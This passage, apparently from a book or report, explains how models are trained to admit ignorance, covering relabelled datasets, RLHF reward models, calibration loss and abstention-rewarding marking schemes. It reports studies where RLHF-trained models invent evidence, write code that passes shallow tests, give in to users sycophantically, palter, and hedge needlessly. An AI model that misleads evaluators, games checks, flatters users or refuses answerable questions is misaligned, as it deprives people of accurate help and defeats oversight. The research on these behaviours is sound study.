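The researchers ran a more useful version of the test with trivia questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question, used the number of wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was, and trained three models. They trained the first on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. They trained the second on "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, and it replied "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar.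 They trained the third on just as many "I don't know" replies, but attached them to random questions, and it abstained about as often on questions it could answer as on questions it couldn't.

An expert who adds admissions of ignorance to the training data therefore teaches the model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. Schulman expected reinforcement learning to teach the model when. The alternative is to keep training by imitation but match the examples to what the model knows.

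### Building an "I don't know" dataset

A developer can make such examples from any collection of questions with known answers. As in the training of P(IK), the model first answers each question several times, and an automatic grader compares the answers with the answer key. The share of right answers estimates how reliably the model can recall the fact. The developer then sets a cut-off, keeps the correct answer as the training label for questions at or above it, and uses "I don't know" as the label for the rest. The same model is fine-tuned on the resulting examples. Because the labels come from the answer key and the grader, nobody has to judge which facts the model can recall.

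The counts below are invented to illustrate how the cut-off works.

| Question | Right answers out of 10 | Label if 1 is enough | Label if 5 are needed | Label if 9 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | 10 | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | 8 | George Eliot | George Eliot | I don't know |
| When did the Suez Canal open? | 4 | 1869 | I don't know | I don't know |
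| Who was the first mayor of a certain small town? | 1 | (the name) | I don't know | I don't know |
| When was a certain village doctor born? | 0 | I don't know | I don't know | I don't know |

If the model answered all five questions once, it would get 2.3 right and 2.7 wrong on average. Suppose fine-tuning makes it follow the labels perfectly without changing what it knows. With the lowest cut-off, it would still average 2.3 right answers, but only 1.7 wrong ones. A cut-off of five right answers would reduce the averages to 1.8 right and 0.2 wrong. A cut-off of nine would leave one right answer and no wrong ones, but the model would then decline to name the author of *Middlemarch*, which it gets right four times out of five. The best cut-off depends on how much worse a false answer is than a missing one.

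Gekhman and colleagues tried the most lenient version, in which "I don't know" replaced an answer only if all 170 attempts had failed. Half of the training questions met that condition. Without relabelling, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right and 57.0% wrong. With relabelling, it answered 58.7% of the questions, and 61.8of those answers were right. Across all the test questions, it got about 36% right and 22% wrong, and abstained on 41%. False answers fell by about 35 percentage points because the model answered fewer questions, and right answers fell by about 7 points. Relabelling also removed the harm from long training. After 50 passes, 61.8% of the model's answers were still right, though it answered only 55.6% of the questions.

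### Early versions of the method

Zhang, Diao and colleagues used a simpler procedure in *R-Tuning* (2023), on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, which are small by current standards. They asked the model each training question only once. They kept the correct answer in every example and added "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. An unsure example still trains the model to give an answer it did not have, though with a warning.

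Zhang and colleagues scored the result by average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are the right ones. They compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. On subjects covered in training, R-Tuning scored higher in all six pairings of model and dataset, but by less than one point in five of them. On subjects held out of training, it scored higher in four pairings and lower in two. The largest model gained 13 points on one dataset and 10 on the other, while the middle one lost more than 3 points on one of them. Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a skill that carries over from one task to another, but these results, from training on one dataset at a time, clearly support that only for the largest model. When they trained on five datasets together, the advantage did extend to a sixth, unseen dataset.

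Before any fine-tuning, the models also did well on the questions that their R-Tuned versions answered. This suggests that R-Tuning improved the models' selection of questions more than the accuracy of their answers. Average precision measures only how a model ranks its answers, so it doesn't show how many right answers a given cut-off would withhold.

In a variant, the researchers sorted the questions by how much ten sampled answers to each one disagreed, and labelled the more uncertain half "unsure". This usually raised average precision further, and the sorting needed no answer key. But a fixed half is a crude cut-off. If a model can answer 90 of every 100 questions, this method would wrongly label at least 40 of those 90 "unsure".

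*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) samples ten answers per question and grades them, so if three of the ten are correct, the question's expected accuracy is 0.3. It also scores abstention. *Prudence* measures how consistently a model declines questions it can't answer, and *over-conservativeness* measures how often it declines questions it can. A prompt that invites the model to admit ignorance is an alternative that needs no training, but the paper notes that its effect depends heavily on the wording.

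### Keeping the reliable part of an answer

A biography may contain eight true claims and two false ones, and a solution to a maths problem may go wrong only at the fifth step. Labelling the whole reply "I don't know" would discard the correct parts, so Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, relabel fragments of the reply instead.

A 2025 preprint of *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* describes training a model to imitate trimmed versions of its own replies. The base model sees four worked examples and writes a reply to a training question. A program splits the reply into separate claims, reasoning steps or lines of code. Another language model, Llama 3 405B, checks each piece against a reference, such as a Wikipedia article for a biography or a worked solution for a maths problem. The procedure deletes false claims from a biography. In a maths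 solution, each step depends on the ones before it, so the procedure cuts everything from the first error onwards and writes "Unsure from here".

To adjust how cautious the model becomes, the researchers sample five replies and trim the best, second best or third best. A worse reply has more errors to remove, so it teaches the model to stop sooner. Using either of the two worst replies could produce a model that writes almost nothing.

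The researchers used HALT to train four models, including Llama 3 70B, on biographies, maths, medical questions and programming. Across all settings, the average share of correct fragments rose by 15%. In the most cautious setting, the share for a single Llama 3 70B trained on all four kinds of task rose from 51% to 87%. This large improvement came with a loss of nearly half of the correct content. The model's completeness, which is the number of right fragments divided by the number a full answer needs, was 25%, which is 53% of an ordinarily fine-tuned model's. A rough estimate from these averages is that for every 100 fragments needed, ordinary fine-tuning supplied 47 right ones and 45 wrong ones, while HALT supplied 25 right ones and 4 wrong ones.

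Shorter replies contain fewer errors whatever is cut, so the researchers also trained models on replies after cutting fragments from the end without checking them. HALT usually balanced correctness and completeness better than this control. It also usually did better than a method that either answers in full or abstains. When GPT-5 compared the replies of a less cautious HALT model with those of the base model, it preferred HALT's in 66% of cases for biographies but in only 42% to 45% for the other tasks, where a missing ending matters more. In another version, the model writes the whole reply and marks the doubtful part as uncertain. The unmarked parts were about as reliable as ordinary HALT's replies, and the user could still see the rest.

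In one of the preprint's preliminary tests, which bears on Schulman's argument, the researchers fine-tuned models on either the reference answers to maths, medical and programming questions or the best of five replies that the model itself had written. Models trained on the reference answers scored only about 2 to 4 percentage points higher on average. At least on these tasks, training on answers better than the model's own added little to its abilities, and most of the benefit of examples came from teaching it to use the abilities it already had.

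The main experiments trained and tested HALT on the same four kinds of task, so they don't show whether a model that has learned to stop at the right point in a biography would do so in, say, a legal memo.

### Questions about things that do not exist

All of these methods have to find out what a particular model knows. *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2026) avoids this by asking about terms that nobody could know. Its dataset, HypoTermInstruct, uses 676 made-up terms. Searches of three search engines and Dolma, a large public collection of training text, found no trace of them. Each question about a made-up term also includes a real one, and the right reply explains the real term and says that the other doesn't appear to exist. Three large models, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote the example answers, and an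 automatic check removed those that accepted an invented term or denied a real one.

The researchers compared models fine-tuned on 68,856 ordinary examples with models fine-tuned on the same set after HypoTermInstruct examples replaced about 13% of it. The 400 pairs covered the base and instruction-tuned versions of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The test questions came from technology and social media, two topics left out of the training data.

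| Median change in score | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Gemma 3 4B, base | Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of invented terms | +0.19 | +1.15 | +24.95 | +25.91 |
| True claims in longer texts (FactScore) | +0.39 | +0.86 | +0.69 | +0.61 |
| Explicit refusals on real terms | +0.10 | +0.19 | +1.84 | +1.41 |
| Safety | −1.87 | −0.58 | −2.29 | −0.46 |

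The Gemma models learned the behavior and applied it to new topics, while the Llama models hardly changed. Over-refusal stayed low. Explicit refusals on real terms rose by less than two points, but replies that didn't mention the terms became rarer, so the models gave substantive answers to slightly more questions about real things. Safety scores fell significantly for the base versions, which had not had safety training.

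The gain on ordinary facts was below one point in every case, even for the Gemma models that improved by 25 points on invented terms. Practice at rejecting strange terms is unlikely to help when the name is familiar and only the fact is missing, as in the Karpathy example.

### When the labels go out of date

Later training can make the labels in an "I don't know" dataset wrong. Gekhman and colleagues tested a model on a category of facts it had always recalled, which would have kept their answers in such a dataset at any cut-off. After long training on unknown facts, the model got only 55.8% of the questions in that category right. Fine-tuning it on the old labels would then train it to assert many facts it no longer recalls reliably, which the labels were supposed to prevent.

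Labels can also become too pessimistic as the model improves. Among facts the model had recalled only sometimes, accuracy was 60.1% after short training on always-recalled facts and 69.9% after short training on other sometimes-recalled facts. A developer who had labelled these questions before the training, using a high cut-off, would teach the improved model to decline some questions it had just become able to answer.

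A different base model has different gaps. Giving it the old labels would repeat Goldberg's case of a student that copies another model's abstentions. HALT, for example, therefore needs new replies and new checks for each base model. This can take a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to sort their questions for one model. Ten samples per question take far less computation, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) proposes a two-stage method that improves a model's expressed confidence with few labelled examples.

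HypoTermInstruct largely avoids this problem, because a term that doesn't exist is unknown to every model. Its labels could still become outdated. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel have released their test questions, and if the invented terms spread across the web, they may appear in future models' pretraining data.

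## Human ratings, and what raters fail to notice

Judging an answer is easier than writing one, so developers also teach models by having people compare answers the models wrote. Schulman expected reinforcement learning to teach models when to admit ignorance. A rater can prefer an honest "I don't know" to an invented film title, but only if the rater notices that the title is invented.

### From rankings to a reward

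*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers. A contractor then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

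The researchers used these pairs to train the reward model, a language model altered to give each answer a single score, r, instead of predicting the next token. The difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by 1 point and 88% if A leads by 2. As in pretraining, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which here is the rater's choice. If A leads by 2 points, the penalty is 0.13 when the rater chose A and 2.13 when the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to predict the raters' choices as well as possible, so truth affects a score only to the extent that it affected those choices.

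Raters disagree, which limits how well a reward model can predict their choices. Two contractors made the same choice about 73% of the time. Reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model answers new prompts. For each answer, it earns

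r − β × ln(P_new ÷ P_start)

Here P_new is the probability that the model now gives the answer, and P_start is the probability that it gave the answer before this stage. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, with strength β. Without it, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. The RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture on this problem, treats a reward model's accuracy as a proxy for a proxy, because the reward model learns from data that only partly capture people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some ordinary pretraining into this stage, which reduced the drop in performance that RLHF had caused on other language tasks.

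Even with the penalty, a slight preference among raters can produce a strong bias in the model. Without the pretraining term, the total is highest when the model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r ÷ β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to word an answer confidently or with hedging, and raters prefer the confident wording 55% of the time. That corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points in r. If β is 0.1, the confident wording becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the hedged one, and the model uses it 88% of the time.

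### Fewer fabrications, with the same knowledge

The best-known evidence for RLHF comes from InstructGPT. Contractors checked its output on tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. But GPT-3 had received no post-training, so the comparison combines the effects of training on example answers and training on ratings. The examples must account for some of the improvement, since models trained on them alone also hallucinated less than the base models.

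Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3, although the smallest version did slightly worse. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative replies, which avoided some errors, while GPT-3 was more inclined to state falsehoods.

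InstructGPT could also be needlessly cautious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", and the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general. Raters can evidently push a model towards caution as well as confidence, but preferring either tone does not teach the model which questions it can answer.

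In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on the company's internal factuality tests, but the two models differed in their pretraining, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings either. The TruthfulQA results are more revealing because OpenAI tested GPT-4 both before and after RLHF. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the version after RLHF was much better. OpenAI had not checked whether its post-training data contained any of the test questions.

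On average, GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, so RLHF probably mostly taught it to choose the truth over a familiar saying when it had the information to do so. One of the test questions is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. The proverb is common in text, so a base model may repeat it, and a rater can easily see that it is wrong.

Raters are much less likely to catch an error in an obscure biography. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary post-training did not make models more factually accurate and often made them state more falsehoods. It traces part of the problem to training on information unfamiliar to the model, as Gekhman and colleagues did for fine-tuning.

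### How a calibrated model becomes overconfident

The same GPT-4 report shows that calibration worsened after post-training. OpenAI took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability GPT-4 gave each of the four options. OpenAI then grouped the options by probability and calculated how often those in each group were right.

Calibration can get worse even if the raters have no biases. Suppose that, given the evidence in a model's memory, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. Pretraining penalises the model least, on average, if it reports exactly those probabilities. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the answers the model gives. If each right answer earns 1 point, choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.52 points on average, while always choosing A earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the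 probability of A towards 100%, though A is still right only 60% of the time. The drift penalty slows this but does not remove the incentive.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests several reward schemes without human raters, using reinforcement learning to train small Qwen and Gemma models on maths problems. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfident models, except in one case where badly formatted answers interfered with the measurement.

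Kadavath and colleagues found that one adjustment to all of a model's probabilities largely corrected the miscalibration caused by RLHF. That fits this explanation, because exaggerated probabilities can still rank the answers in the right order. But the adjustment only changes numbers inside the model. Users read the words of the reply, and people's reactions to those words are another source of overconfidence.

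### The advantage of sounding sure

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters' overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error but give too little weight to false and inconsistent statements. They then varied the assertiveness and complexity of generated answers. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also affected the errors they reported when asked specifically about errors. Asking raters to look for mistakes is therefore not enough to separate accuracy from tone. The study also offers preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

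*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. Nobody relied on answers that began "I am not confident, maybe it's", and 4% did so after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The figure was 64% after "I believe it's", 84% after "I am sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's".

It makes sense to rely less on a hedged answer, since that is the purpose of a calibrated hedge. But such reactions cause problems when they become training data. A rater who doesn't know the answer may have to choose between a hedged reply and one that states a date firmly. If the rater picks the firm one, the reward model is trained to score doubt lower, whether or not the date is right. Zhou and colleagues found this bias against expressions of uncertainty in the preference data that developers use for RLHF.

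Reward models can acquire the same bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models tended to prefer answers with high stated confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. The paper proposes two corrections. One adds confidence statements to the reward model's training data to teach it when high confidence deserves a high score. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts each score during reinforcement learning, using a running average of earlier scores to estimate whether the answer is good enough to justify its confidence.

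*One Bias After Another* (2026) revises this picture with a test that adds "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the end of a correct answer and records which version the reward model scores highest. Some models strongly preferred particular labels. In others, including two built on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the preferred label corresponded fairly well to whether the answer was correct. The study also tried to remove the bias by deleting the directions in a reward model's activations that predict which label it will choose, but in a model with little bias, this may remove useful information about confidence.

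*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead proposes adding a calibration penalty to the reward. The penalty is the gap between the model's probability for its chosen option and the result, which counts as 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calculating it would require an answer key, which open-ended questions usually lack. The penalty would also still favour overconfidence. If an answer is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.42 for a model with 70% confidence and 0.30 for one with 100% confidence.

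Features other than confidence can also distort a reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests models on pairs of answers that differ in a single feature. The models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. When one answer was vaguer or contained more jargon, the models' choices differed from people's more than half the time, so these preferences can't simply be copies of human ones. A preference for longer answers matters for fabrication because every added detail is another claim that could be false.

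*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating for evaluator satisfaction, an increase of 48%. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric and weasel words, made more unverified claims, and paltered more, meaning it misled people with statements that were literally true. Checking only for false sentences would miss much of this.

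Better instructions can reduce some of these biases, but they can't create opinions that raters don't have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked for one. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. People can reasonably differ about harm, but inconsistent ratings on a question about a birthday usually reflect a lack of information, which a rater could fix by looking up the date.

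### When the rater already has an opinion

Raters can rank even a well-informed answer lower if it contradicts them. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of free-form writing task.

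Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause of sycophancy in the ratings. In existing data on human preferences, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Given a convincingly written sycophantic answer and a correct one, both people and reward models sometimes chose the sycophantic answer. Selecting or training for answers that a reward model scored highly sometimes made the answers less truthful. These results connect raters' choices to the behaviour of the finished assistants, but the researchers claim only that the ratings are likely part of the cause.

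In their own study of misleading answers, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out a limitation of the human comparison. The people in that comparison judged answers from a model explicitly told to deceive them, so it shows that raters can fall for such answers, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to the released assistants. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One, giving up a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version. Since post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't rely on human ratings, those ratings can't be the whole explanation.

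When a user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones, whereas a sensible student would give way more readily when unsure. A model can therefore have a usable signal of its own confidence and not use it when a user disagrees.

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five definitions of sycophancy in use and objects that the research doesn't measure whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. This omission matters more when a model praises a user's poem than when it answers a factual question, because an answer key can show that the model has dropped a correct answer. It matters a great deal for developers who collect approval from users, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in 2025.

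### Wrong answers that pass inspection

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of what raters miss. The researchers gave tasks with known answers to models before and after RLHF, and had people judge the output of both. Approval should rise in either case, but correctness should rise with it only if RLHF teaches models to be right rather than just to look right.

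One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model, Llama 2 7B, had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and once with a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The other task was writing programs, for which the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated human checking. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest official tests.

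Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers to the questions. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten computing students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced the output.

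Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose in all of them.

| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Mistaken judgements, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted as right, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
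| Evaluators who made more mistakes | 71% | 76% | 90% |

After the language model was trained with the specialised reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing between two possible answers. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

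The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the earlier one often produced nonsense or argued for one option and then supported the other. The later version stuck to its choice and backed it with plausible statistics or selected quotations. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the few tests they wrote themselves. Its faulty programs often passed all of those tests. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

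Wen and colleagues tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe on the model's activations, but it did little better than chance. The same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code. A detector that finds deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises unintentionally in training.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that these results come from a setup with serious faults. They found that the code cut the stories off so early that the model being trained saw only 482 tokens. They asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged 86% to 88% of the questions no longer answerable. The reward models saw only the question, the two options and the argument, with no story at all. Neither the model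 being trained nor the reward models could tell which answer was right, so the main thing left to reward was a persuasive argument. When the critics reran the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the experiment with the general reward model and reran it. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason in writing before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had originally stayed at about 50%. With the new model but the old shortened stories, accuracy remained close to chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in what the model learned.

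The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters often can't check long documents either. That is true of some ratings, particularly those from users asking about things they don't know, but it doesn't describe a developer who could have given the reward model the story. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how far this experiment measures it. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the experiment with the specialised reward model, or the programming experiment, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The programming experiment rewarded programs that passed two easy tests, and it remains the better evidence that a model can learn to satisfy a shallow check. The size of the effect in ordinary RLHF is still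 unknown.

### Teachers who can check

In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct according to the answer key or the full set of tests. The models gave more right answers, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests a remedy, but most real questions have no answer key, so developers have to improve the check in other ways.

Hiring experts helps only if they have time and something to check against. Wen's evaluators could read or program well, and the programmers could also run the code. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, notes that groups of experts also disagree with each other. It recommends clear guidelines and asking raters to explain their rankings. Another model can help the rater by writing tests or critiques, but Wen and colleagues say most studies of such help have not tried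 it on errors that people find convincing.

Raters can also judge smaller parts of a response. A single choice between two ten-sentence biographies doesn't show which sentence was false, and one biography may be more accurate while the other is more complete. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu and colleagues (2023) had people mark the location and type of each error. They trained separate reward models for different kinds of error, such as false facts, irrelevant material and missing information. The model being trained could then receive a score after each sentence, and a confident tone in one place could less easily offset a false date in another.

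Other researchers replace the rater's overall impression with a fact check. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built pairs in which the preferred answer was the more factual one, and trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model. It uses the reward model's formula, but takes β × ln(P_new ÷ P_start) as the answer's score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) gives the resulting loss, which in the notation above is

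loss = −ln σ(β × ln[P_new(preferred) ÷ P_start(preferred)] − β × ln[P_new(rejected) ÷ P_start(rejected)])

where σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. To make the pairs, the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt and scored their claims with VeriScore, an automatic fact checker. They discarded prompts that yielded no suitable pair and kept about 3,700 pairs. The teacher in this procedure is a program that consults evidence, and nobody has to rate anything. The *FLAME* researchers combined a similar DPO stage with supervised fine-tuning designed to avoid unfamiliar facts. Their models became more factual and still followed instructions well.

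Ordinary DPO trains on each answer as a whole, even when the answer mixes true and false sentences. Suppose the preferred answer has four true sentences and one false one, while the rejected answer has two true sentences and three false ones. Training then encourages the false sentence in the preferred answer and discourages the true ones in the rejected answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) corrects this by using a separate model to label each sentence as true or false. The model being trained then learns only from the true sentences in the preferred answer and the false sentences in the rejected one.

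The checkers also make mistakes, and a model trained against a checker may learn to exploit those mistakes, just as it can exploit a rater's liking for statistics. For summaries, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) derives preferences from several checkers instead of one.

Even a perfect checker can reward a model for saying less. *Mask-DPO* ranks answers by the share of their sentences that are correct. A biography with nine true sentences and one false one scores 90%, while a biography with one safe sentence scores 100% and is preferred. A model trained on such pairs would make fewer false statements, but it would also leave out true ones, in this case eight of the nine.

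## Marking schemes that penalise wrong answers and credit "I don't know"

Human raters can miss errors, so developers can instead choose questions with known answers and have a program mark the replies. What the model learns then depends on the marking scheme, especially on whether a wrong answer scores lower than no answer.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose an exam gives 1 mark for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. A student whose chance of being right is q can expect this many marks from answering:

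q − (1 − q) × L

The result is above zero only if q is greater than

t = L ÷ (1 + L)

so t is the *confidence threshold*, the chance of being right above which answering beats abstaining. If L is 3, t is 0.75. A student who is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 marks and should abstain, while one who is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 and should answer. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50% and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so guessing always pays, even if the guess is a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

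An examiner can set the same threshold without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75, a student should answer only when more than 75% sure.

The right penalty depends on the harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, ranks a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. That ranking implies some penalty for wrong answers but doesn't specify its size.

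### What the main benchmarks reward

The same *Nature* article that proves the pretraining theorems examines ten widely used benchmarks from four leaderboards. They include the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the software problems in SWE-bench, and the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know".

The tenth benchmark, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points. A "fair" reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" can score lower than a fabrication.

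Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so a technique that reduces fabrication can appear to make a model worse. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding separate hallucination tests won't solve this while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Their survey shows which behaviour the scores favour, but not how strongly they influence any company's decisions.

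### Stating the marking scheme in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, in which each question includes its marking scheme. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The same benchmark can then test a model at several penalties. A good model would make its best guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain more as the penalty rises.

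In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models with the SimpleQA questions, running each model with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| | No scheme stated, L = 0 | No scheme stated, L = 1 | Scheme stated, L = 0 | Scheme stated, L = 1 |
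|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the safeguard lowered it for every model. Judging by its scores, GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42% and its wrong ones from about 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a change that removed two thirds of the false answers. When the questions included the marking scheme, the safeguard improved every score. At L = 0, however, the instructions ruled out abstaining, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

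At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the questions stated the penalty. Each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. Telling a model the penalty for an error evidently doesn't make it cautious enough, so the caution would have to come from training. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model needs a sensible default.

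### How marks become training

The marks can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the training experiments below, a program or another model grades the model's answers, mostly against an answer key. People wrote most of the questions and chose the marks, but no expert reads the answers during training.

Most of these experiments use *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. The model first writes a group of answers, often eight or more, and the grader gives each one a reward. The training program then calculates each answer's *advantage*:

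advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage. It limits how much a single update can change the model and, like RLHF, usually penalises drift from the starting model. It doesn't need a second model to predict how well an answer should score, because it uses the group's average instead.

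The advantages below are for invented groups of eight answers. The "accuracy only" scheme gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, while the three-way scheme gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Group of eight | Abstaining, accuracy only | Wrong answer, accuracy only | Abstaining, three-way | Wrong answer, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 right, 2 abstained | −1.73 | none | −1.73 | none |
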